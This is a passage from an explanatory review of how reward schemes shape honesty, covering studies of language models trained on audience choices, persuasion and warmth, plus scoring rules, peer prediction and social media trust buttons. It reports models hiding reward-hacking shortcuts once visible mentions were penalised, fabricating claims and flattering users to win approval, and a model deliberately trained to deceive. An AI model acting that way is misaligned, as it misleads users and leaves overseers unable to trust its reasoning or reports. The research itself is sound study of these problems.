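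If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. The number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so counting only those would have suggested an improvement. In a comparable run without the reasoning on view, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of them. This was one small run and was not about agreement with users, but it shows how penalising a visible sign of bad behaviour can remove the sign without stopping the behaviour.

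### Competing for an audience

Developers can also train a model to win customers, votes or attention. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in this way using simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

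The audience consisted of 20 fictional people with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each compared two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways:

- In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience had chosen, along with the reasoning that led to it.
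- In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each member of the audience had thought.

The measure of success was how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's. A separate model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and flagged false claims and other harmful content.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the social media figures come from the same model and training method. Both sales figures are for Llama, but the increase in sales comes from rejection fine-tuning and the increase in deceptive marketing from text feedback. The vote gain is for Llama, while the increase in election disinformation is for Qwen. For text feedback, which had slightly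 larger average gains, the table gives the gains and harms for the same model.

| Task and model | Audience choosing the trained model's message | False messages before | False messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
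| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Some of the false claims were small. A trained version of Qwen or Llama described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. One post raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from 78 to 80.

El and Zou also looked for populist language in the campaign statements and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. Including these, harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. In the two exceptions, Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after either kind of training, although the audience preferred them. So training on an audience's choices doesn't always increase falsehood, even on a single task.

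These behaviours were rare, so the relative increases look more dramatic than the absolute ones. False posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 in a thousand to 48, and deceptive marketing pitches rose by 14.0%, from about 23 in a thousand to 26. Even after training, Qwen's posts contained less disinformation than Llama's.

The flags are uncertain. When El and Zou compared them with human judgements, the two matched in 18 of 20 cases for four kinds of harm and 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. Half of the cases in that check were harmful, whereas nearly all messages in ordinary use are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms could account for many of the flags. But false alarms that are equally common before and after training would not produce a rise in flags.

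In the sales test, the audience hardly preferred Qwen's trained version to the untrained one, yet false claims rose by 40%. With so little gain in customers, that increase may have come from the additional training itself. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, which does not separate the effect of the audience's choices from other effects of training.

The gains are also shares of forced choices between two messages, not sales or votes, and a real customer can choose not to buy. The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check a claim against the product description. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge and might punish fabrication, which could reduce the harm. They obtained similar results when they described the simulated audience by age, education and income instead of biography, but GPT-4o-mini made the choices in both cases. They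 also tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI rejected the job under its rules on election content.

### Selecting for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with a model. In the treatment group, the model argued for that position. Another model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

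The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, a language model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. For two Llama models with only general training in conversation, this method increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It made the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

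Selection had less effect on commercial models, increasing persuasion by an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may be more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose from.

Training on successful messages had a different result from selecting new ones. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points, and persuasion did not change significantly. One possible reason is that many of those conversations came from larger models, which tended to be both more persuasive and more accurate.

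The reward model seems to have worked largely by favouring replies with more information. Across prompting strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. A listener heard roughly 15 true claims and 10 false ones in the first case, and at most 8 true and 2 false in the second.

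The false claims do not appear to have caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, which increased the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. Across all the conditions, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Listeners may therefore respond to the amount of information without rewarding falsehood, while a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. Listeners' responses do not correct these errors, because false claims are not noticeably less persuasive than true ones.

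Accuracy dropped more between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained for its own reasons. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not published how it trained the two versions differently, so the comparison cannot show what caused the gain in persuasiveness or the loss of accuracy.

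The experiments measured the accuracy of the models' claims and the change in participants' political opinions, but not whether participants' factual beliefs became more accurate. Someone who heard 15 true claims and 10 false ones could be better or worse informed than someone who heard 8 true ones and 2 false ones, depending on which claims they remembered and how much each one mattered.

### Warmth and mistakes

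A model's tone can affect its accuracy even if the model isn't trained on anyone's reactions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language but the same content. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten responses.

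The researchers tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on one of the general knowledge tests, at 4.9. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the larger differences occurred when users added emotions or mistaken beliefs to their questions. When users expressed sadness, for example, the average difference rose to 11.9 points.

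To check whether any extra training would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the difference in error rates only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from a drop of 8.6 points for the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the problem.

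Warmth helps make a message appealing, but the experiment suggests that it also makes these models less accurate. When a model is trained on approval, raters who like warmth could therefore lower its accuracy even if they have no preference for false answers. However, the warm models in the experiment learned from rewritten text rather than from raters, so the experiment doesn't show how much warmer training on approval makes a model.

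Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften or avoid difficult truths when they want to be kind, so a model trained on human writing may associate a warm tone with agreement. Training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, might weaken that association. They have not tested this, and they don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will have the same effect.

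### What a sycophancy score measures

Ibrahim and colleagues also compared each model's answers to the same questions with and without a mistaken belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking about the capital of France. When the user stated a mistaken belief, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. That gap was about 3.6 points larger than the gap without a stated belief, so most of it was not a response to what the user believed. Testing only questions with mistaken beliefs would have made all 11 points look like sycophancy.

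Even a careful test of this kind is one-sided if it includes only false beliefs. Suppose users are right 70% of the time and a model always contradicts them. The model never agrees with a false belief, so it gets a perfect sycophancy score, but it is wrong at least 70% of the time. A test therefore also has to check whether the model agrees with users who are right.

Researchers disagree about what sycophancy includes. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief, but note that others include emotional validation, excessive praise, moral approval and acceptance of the way a user frames a question. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that research communities define both warmth and sycophancy differently. A model could therefore become less sycophantic by one definition and more sycophantic by another.

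Many of the broader cases have no correct answer to compare responses with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied people seeking advice about personal conflicts, and treated a response as non-sycophantic if it matched the consensus of other people. Consensus is a reasonable standard for whether someone behaved badly in a social situation, but it can be wrong, and other people hear only one side of the story.

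Companies that report their own scores can also choose what to compare them with. The blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google compared its new model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always came out ahead. thezvi gives sycophancy as the clearest case. Each comparison can be accurate while the selection gives readers too favourable an impression, as when a company reports only the best of 100 genuine results.

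### Warning the listener

In theory, a listener who knows about a sender's bias can correct for it. For example, a user who knows that a chatbot would take their side in any dispute has no reason to treat its support as evidence that they are right. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning users is enough to make them correct for the bias.

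The 2,610 participants each spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The third also said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

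Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and reported how far they thought they had been in the right and whether they intended to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference from the group without a label, in standard deviations.

| Label | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Its perceived objectivity | Belief in being right | Intention to repair the conflict |
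|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective. None of the changes in the last two columns was statistically significant. The evidence against an effect is stronger for the intention to repair the conflict, where the 95% confidence interval for the most detailed label rules out an increase of more than 0.09. For belief in being right, the interval includes reductions of up to 0.20, larger than the 0.15 the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting, so the labels may have slightly reduced it.

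Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment cannot show what proportion of the chatbot's influence remained despite the labels. Evidence of this influence comes from earlier experiments, including two in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which randomly assigned 1,604 people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic responses. In the first, 804 people read about hypothetical dilemmas, and in the second, 800 discussed their own conflicts in a live chat. The sycophantic responses made people less willing to repair their relationships.

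Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work mainly by making people feel understood, and the labels did not change whether they felt that way. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it is flattering them. Or the warning may have given them a false sense of understanding how the system worked, making them more willing to rely on it.

The labels also told people much less about the chatbot's bias than the client in the cheap-talk game knows about the adviser's. A user who reads that a chatbot "may" agree with them when they are wrong still doesn't know how often that happens or whether it is happening now. If they already believed they were right, the chatbot's agreement will seem correct. A label saying that the chatbot was instructed to side with the user whatever they had done would have been a stronger test of whether people can discount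 flattery.

The two warnings lowered people's stated likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. If people acted on this, a warning could reduce demand for a flattering chatbot, even though it did little to change how they responded to advice they had already received.

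## Paying senders for accuracy

Warning listeners about a sender's bias leaves them to correct for it and doesn't change the sender's reward. Someone who controls the reward could tie it to accuracy, but they need something to compare the message with. Their options depend on whether anyone learns the truth, how soon, and what else the sender could gain.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes it will rain tomorrow with probability p and reports a probability r. A scoring rule sets a payment that depends on r and on whether it rains. The rule is proper if reporting r = p maximises the forecaster's expected payment, and strictly proper if no other report does.

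Many payment rules that look reasonable still reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and the forecaster's payment is reduced by the distance between the reported probability and the outcome. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so they have an incentive to claim certainty.

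The quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the distance. If x is the outcome, the payment is:

S = 1 − (x − r)²

The forecaster loses (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it does not, so the expected loss is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report r does not affect p(1 − p). The other term is zero if r equals p and positive otherwise, so no other report is as good as the honest one.

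The logarithmic rule pays ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it does not. The expected payment is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p. This rule penalises false certainty much more than the quadratic rule does. When a forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.99, this lowers their expected payment by 0.08 under the quadratic rule and 0.78 under the logarithmic one.

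Both rules also reward knowledge. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always reports 0.3 has an average quadratic score of 0.79, while one who always knows whether it will rain scores 1. The payment formula is fixed in advance, whereas the evaluators in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model could form any opinion of a forecaster's ability once they saw the outcome.

Paying senders for accuracy cannot correct sincere mistakes they have no way of noticing. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, 350 American crowd workers judged 20 politically charged messages about research findings. The researchers had changed half of the messages to contradict the evidence. Some participants earned an extra 10 cents for each message they classified correctly, but, as the title indicates, partisan belief resisted the incentive.

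The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will move the report towards 0.5, where the quadratic payment is the same whatever happens. The usual fix is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and found that participants reported less truthfully when they had information about the incentives. People may therefore misreport their beliefs even under a rule that makes honesty optimal in theory.

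### When the sender has another stake

Now suppose the forecaster is an analyst who predicts whether a takeover will happen, and whose bank profits if it looks likely. The analyst gains k for each unit of reported probability, and the score has a weight of s. The analyst's expected payoff is:

s[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] + kr

Its slope with respect to r is −2s(r − p) + k, which is zero at:

r = p + k/(2s)

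With s = 1 and k = 0.2, the analyst adds 0.1 to every probability. Kartik's model of lying costs produces the same kind of exaggeration. Here the score acts as the cost, even though nobody can observe the analyst's belief.

A listener who knows k and s can recover the analyst's belief exactly by subtracting 0.1 from the report. This doesn't work for beliefs above 0.9, because they all lead to a report of 1.

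A listener who does not know k cannot do this. Suppose half of analysts have no stake and the other half have k = 0.4, which leads them to add 0.2. A report of 0.7 could come from an analyst with no stake who believes 0.7, or from one with a stake who believes 0.5. If both are equally likely, the listener's best estimate is 0.6, which is wrong by 0.1 either way.

Raising s reduces the exaggeration whether or not the listener knows k, but it can be expensive. If an analyst gains $10,000 by moving the reported probability from 0 to 1, s must be $500,000 to limit the exaggeration to one percentage point. An analyst who believes 0.7 and reports it would then receive $455,000 if the takeover happened and $255,000 if it did not. An entry fee could recover most of this money, but the analyst would still bear the risk of a $200,000 difference between the two outcomes.

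### Peer prediction

Nobody can score a restaurant review or a moral judgement against an outcome. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) shows how to score one person's report against another's instead.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Customers have a good experience 80% of the time if the product is good and 40% of the time if it is bad. Ann and Ben have both bought it. Ann's experience is evidence about the product, and so about Ben's experience. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ben had a good experience is 2/3 if Ann did and 1/2 if she did not.

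A review site that knows these figures can turn Ann's report into a forecast of Ben's. If she says "good", the site forecasts a 2/3 probability that Ben will say "good", and if she says "bad", it forecasts 1/2. It pays her the quadratic score of that forecast. Her expected payment is highest when the forecast matches the probability she believes. If Ben reports honestly, she can ensure this by reporting honestly too.

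| Ann's experience | Expected payment for saying "good" | Expected payment for saying "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.778 | 0.750 |
| Bad | 0.722 | 0.750 |

Paying Ann just for agreeing with Ben would not work as well. After a bad experience, she would have no reason to prefer either answer, and if the product had a slightly better reputation, she would say "good" whatever her experience. The forecast corrects for how common each answer is.

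Ann gains only 1/36 of a unit of score by being honest. If the shop offers her $1 to say "good", the site must pay more than $36 per unit to keep her honest.

A more serious weakness is that honesty is only one of several equilibria. If Ben says "good" whatever his experience, Ann earns 0.889 by doing the same and 0.75 by saying "bad". Everyone saying "good" is therefore also an equilibrium, and it earns more than honesty, which averages 0.767. This resembles babbling, except that the payment encourages it.

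In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), participants repeatedly played a game that paid them based on one another's reports, and they coordinated on uninformative equilibria. Most participants were consistently truthful when their pay did not depend on other people's reports, so such payments could do harm where people have little reason to lie.

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a fix that uses reports on several products. In a simple version, Ann earns 1 if she and Ben agree about the same product, and loses 1 if her report on one product matches his report on a different one. If everyone always says "good", the gain and the loss cancel and everyone earns zero. If Ann and Ben are honest, they agree about the same product 60% of the time and match on different products 52% of the time, so each earns 0.08 on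 average.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2019) generalised the idea by paying people according to the mutual information between their reports, a measure of how much one report reveals about the other. If Ann has only her own experience to go on, distorting her report can remove information but cannot add any.

Customers usually have information about a product besides their own experience of it, such as its name. Suppose they all say "good" about products with long names and "bad" about the rest, and half of products have long names. Their reports always match on the same product and match half the time on different products, so each customer earns 0.5, about six times as much as an honest customer. Peer prediction rewards whatever people can agree on without consulting each other, which may not be the truth. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) raised this kind of objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation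 via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, and argued for comparing some reports with a trusted evaluation.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Miller and colleagues' method requires the site to know how likely each experience is. Drazen Prelec removed this requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer.

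A person's total score has two parts. The prediction earns more the closer it is to the actual shares. The answer earns:

ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people give it.

The table applies this to many honest customers of the same product. Those with a good experience predict that 2/3 of customers will say "good", and the others predict 1/2.

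| Product | Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "Good" | 0.80 | 0.63 | +0.24 |
| Good | "Bad" | 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.59 |
| Bad | "Good" | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.34 |
| Bad | "Bad" | 0.60 | 0.43 | +0.34 |

A customer who had a good experience believes there is a 2/3 probability that the product is good. Answering "good" gives this customer an expected score of about 0.05, while answering "bad" gives −0.28. After a bad experience, the customer puts the probability at 1/4, and the expected scores are −0.19 for "good" and 0.11 for "bad". The honest answer has the higher expected score in both cases because people treat their own experience as evidence, and so expect it to be more common than others will predict.

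The scores also help a listener choose between answers. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so "no" is more common than people predicted.

The method assumes that everyone starts from the same prior and reasons by Bayes' rule, and Prelec's proof needs a very large number of respondents. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) designed a version for questions with two answers that works with as few as three people. Uninformative equilibria remain a problem. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero. When answers and predictions have equal weight, honest respondents in the example also average zero, because they gain about 0.07 from their answers and lose the same amount on their predictions. They score higher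 than in the uninformative equilibrium only if predictions count for less than answers.

Leslie John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the method in a survey of about 2,000 psychologists, *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. They told one group that honest answers would increase a donation to charity. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since few people would falsely confess to fraud. But respondents could not easily have worked out the scores themselves, so the effect may have come simply from being told that honesty would increase the donation.

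### Language models as peers

Language models are well suited to peer prediction because they can answer thousands of questions without talking to each other. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use it to score a model's answer without knowing the correct one. The score depends on how much the answer helps another model predict what others will answer.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to be deceptive, then retrained it using peer prediction scores as the reward. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model that computed the scores had only 135 million parameters. They also compared peer prediction with the common practice of asking one model to judge another's answers. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model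 was more than 100 times larger.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses several models to evaluate a generator's answers, and rewards the evaluators according to the mutual information between their reports. It reports that this method made answers more accurate on several benchmarks without further training.

These results suggest that a weak evaluator can constrain a strong model if the evaluator can compare the model's answers with others. The long product names are still a concern. Models trained on similar text tend to share misconceptions, and a shared misconception is as useful for predicting other models' answers as a shared truth. Training all the models on such a reward would also encourage them to converge on anything predictable.

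### Judging advice by its results

Listeners sometimes find out whether a message was accurate only after they have acted on it. A shopper learns at home whether a television has the resolution they wanted, but a shopping assistant's developers may ask for a rating at the end of the conversation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared assistants trained on immediate ratings with assistants trained on ratings made in hindsight.

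A shopper who rates an assistant's advice right after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, so the assistant can earn a better rating by raising the shopper's hopes. In the hindsight method, a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome, and the rater sees both before judging the conversation. The advice still affects the rating by influencing what the shopper buys, but the rating no longer depends on the shopper's predictions.

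In each scenario the shopper could choose among three products. The assistant knew their prices and features, and the shopper had to ask for them. Liang and colleagues defined the shopper's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. If the product had every required feature, the utility was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid. During training, Llama-3.1-70B played the rater and simulated the outcomes.

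During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One assistant told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did. When training used ratings made with hindsight, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

The researchers then tested two of the trained assistants on 200 people. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirements and could return it, which gave the regret rate.

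| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. People were about equally happy with both assistants, even though the one trained on immediate ratings left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

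The benefit extended beyond shopping. On a benchmark for false or invented statements, hindsight training raised a model's average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it slightly, to 0.43. The changes in sycophancy were in the same directions but small.

An advantage of hindsight over penalising agreement is that nobody has to detect when an answer supports a false belief. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight works even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, because they don't depend on what the assistant told the shopper. This independence removes the reward for misleading the rater. But if the simulation makes a product look better than it is, the assistant is still rewarded for steering shoppers towards it.

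Hindsight also catches only the mistakes that come to light. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the assistant had wrongly told that no product was suitable would never have found out. Shopping is also an easy case, because a television either has 8K resolution or does not. Medical or financial advice can turn out well by luck, and its effects may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

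### Responding less

A listener who cannot set the sender's pay may still control part of the sender's reward for exaggerating, which grows with the strength of the listener's response. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models senders who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do or say if nothing depended on it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can inflate that action. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Showing the same behaviour to more observers can raise the stakes and so leave the existing observers less well informed.

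As with the analysts whose stake was unknown, the loss of information comes from the differences between senders.

In a later paper, Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, asked how strongly a decision-maker should respond. Let η be the natural action, which the decision-maker wants to match, and γ the gaming ability. If the response rises by β for each unit of the observed claim x, and inflating the claim costs the sender (x − η)²/(2γ), the sender claims:

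x = η + βγ

Suppose that η and γ are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that the decision-maker has already subtracted the average exaggeration. The response βx then misses η by (β − 1)η + β²γ, so the average squared error is:

L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴

A decision-maker who draws the best inference from the claims uses the slope that a regression of η on x would give:

Cov(x, η)/Var(x) = 1/(1 + β²)

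But the claims depend on β, so senders adjust whenever the decision-maker does. The process settles where β = 1/(1 + β²), or β³ + β = 1. This gives a β of about 0.68 and a loss of 0.318.

If the decision-maker can commit to a response in advance, they can choose the β that minimises L. Setting the slope of L to zero gives 2β³ + β = 1, so β is about 0.59 and the loss is 0.289. Part of this loss again comes from missing information, and the rest from misuse of the claims.

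| How the decision-maker responds | β | Loss from uninformative claims | Loss from misusing claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores claims | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes claims at face value | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Draws the best inference | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Commits to respond less | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

At 0.68, the decision-maker is already making the best use of the claims, and a slightly weaker response would use them almost as well. But it would immediately reduce exaggeration, which makes the claims more informative. Frankel and Kartik proved that the best commitment is weaker than the response at any such resting point with a positive β, even if η and γ are correlated.

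The commitment is hard to keep. Once senders have adjusted to a β of 0.59, the best inference from their claims has a slope of about 0.74, so the decision-maker would gain by responding more strongly once. If senders expect that, they exaggerate more, and the benefit disappears. Competition also makes the commitment hard to keep. A bank that gave credit scores less weight than they deserved would lose out to other banks, even if all banks would judge borrowers more accurately by doing it together.

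In this example, committing reduces the loss by only 9%. It can help far more when the senders with the highest natural actions are the worst at gaming. In an extreme case, the best inference from the claims is hardly more accurate than ignoring them, while the best commitment is almost perfectly accurate.

Responding less is the wrong remedy if the decision-maker places enough value on what helps people game the system. For example, the ability to prepare for a test may also help a student at university. In the example above, a decision-maker who wants to match a weighted average of η and γ should respond more strongly than the best inference suggests once the weight on γ exceeds about 0.38.

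An intermediary can partly make up for a receiver's inability to commit to a decision rule. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) considers an agency that sees several features of a borrower and gives the bank only a score. The best score gives some features less weight than their predictive value would justify, to discourage borrowers from distorting them, and gives others more weight so that the score stays correct on average. The bank would undo this reweighting if it could see the features. Its decisions are more accurate than if it saw them, though less accurate than if it could commit to a rule itself. Ball also cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, in which a rule that accounted for manipulation outperformed one that ignored it.

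### Changing the buttons

People who share posts on social media earn likes, which have little to do with accuracy. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (Globig, Holtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether "trust" and "distrust" buttons would provide a better reward. Its six experiments had 951 participants and used simulated platforms.

In the first experiment, participants reacted to 50 true and 50 false posts from a fact-checking website. They pressed "trust" on true posts 9.9 percentage points more often than on false ones, compared with 6.0 points for "like". They pressed "distrust" on false posts 15.6 points more often than on true ones, compared with 3.4 points for "dislike". Democrats used the trust and distrust buttons more accurately than Republicans did, but both groups used them more accurately than the like and dislike buttons.

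New participants then chose which posts to share and saw how many people had reacted to each one they shared. They believed the reactions were live, but the researchers had taken them from the first experiment. The table shows how much more often participants shared true posts than false ones, in percentage points. In the second experiment, each person saw one kind of reaction, and in the third, each saw either "trust" and "distrust" or "like" and "dislike".

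| Reactions shown | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, distrust or both | 18.0 | 10.1 |
| Like, dislike or both | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| None | 8.4 | 0.8 |

Participants did not share fewer posts overall when they received trust reactions, and in the third experiment they shared more. The main findings held in three replications.

The effect on beliefs was weaker. Participants later rated each post's accuracy from 0 to 100. Their average error in the second experiment was 47.2 points with trust reactions and 50.6 with likes. Someone who answered 50 every time would have had an error of 50, so neither group was very good at telling true posts from false. Trust reactions improved accuracy in two other experiments but not in the third.

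In *From Likes to Trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) review their later experiments, which support the same conclusion. Participants were three times more likely to trust accurate posts than inaccurate ones, even when the posts went against their politics. Those who had received trust feedback on 80 posts shared more accurately than those who had received it on 16, so the effect seems to grow with practice. But in their comparison of remedies, Ceylan and Wood say that changing rewards limits the spread of misinformation without making people better at recognising it.

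No major platform has adopted a trust button, and Ceylan and Wood say most of their tests were controlled studies. They point to Reddit, where users vote posts up or down, as a real-world example. Reddit's users report fewer concerns about misinformation than users of other platforms, but Reddit differs from those platforms in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the buttons.

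Field trials have tested related ideas. *Good Question! (2026)* reports an experiment that gave 22,856 users of the programming site Stack Overflow zero, one or two anonymous upvotes on a recent question. The upvotes made people participate more, including by answering other users' questions, so small social rewards do change behaviour on a live platform. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* tested reminders to think about accuracy on 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had shared misinformation the week before, the probability of sharing any in the hour after a reminder fell by 2.6%. The reminders did not change the rewards for sharing, so that figure is a poor guide to the effect of a new button.

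A platform can also change which posts people see. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 500 people reacted to short posts and about 1,000 others read feeds compiled from those posts. Feeds ranked by engagement tended to make readers' beliefs less accurate, although readers thought highly of the posts. Ranking posts by how much they were likely to improve collective accuracy helped only on some topics, mainly those with a factual answer.

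A trust button still rewards senders for readers' reactions. Those reactions depend on what readers find believable, which in the first experiment was only loosely related to what was true. The participants who shared posts could choose only from a fixed set, and the reactions came from people who had seen those posts before anyone was trying to earn their trust. On a real platform, people could write posts to look trustworthy, with invented statistics or a confident tone. None of these experiments tested whether "trust" reactions would still separate true posts from false ones if people did this.

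## Costs, checks and rival senders

Only someone who controls senders' rewards can reward them for accuracy. A listener without that control can sometimes change how the exchange works instead, for example by asking for a signal that would leave a liar worse off, or by hearing from a second sender whose goals differ from the first's.

### Signals that cost liars more

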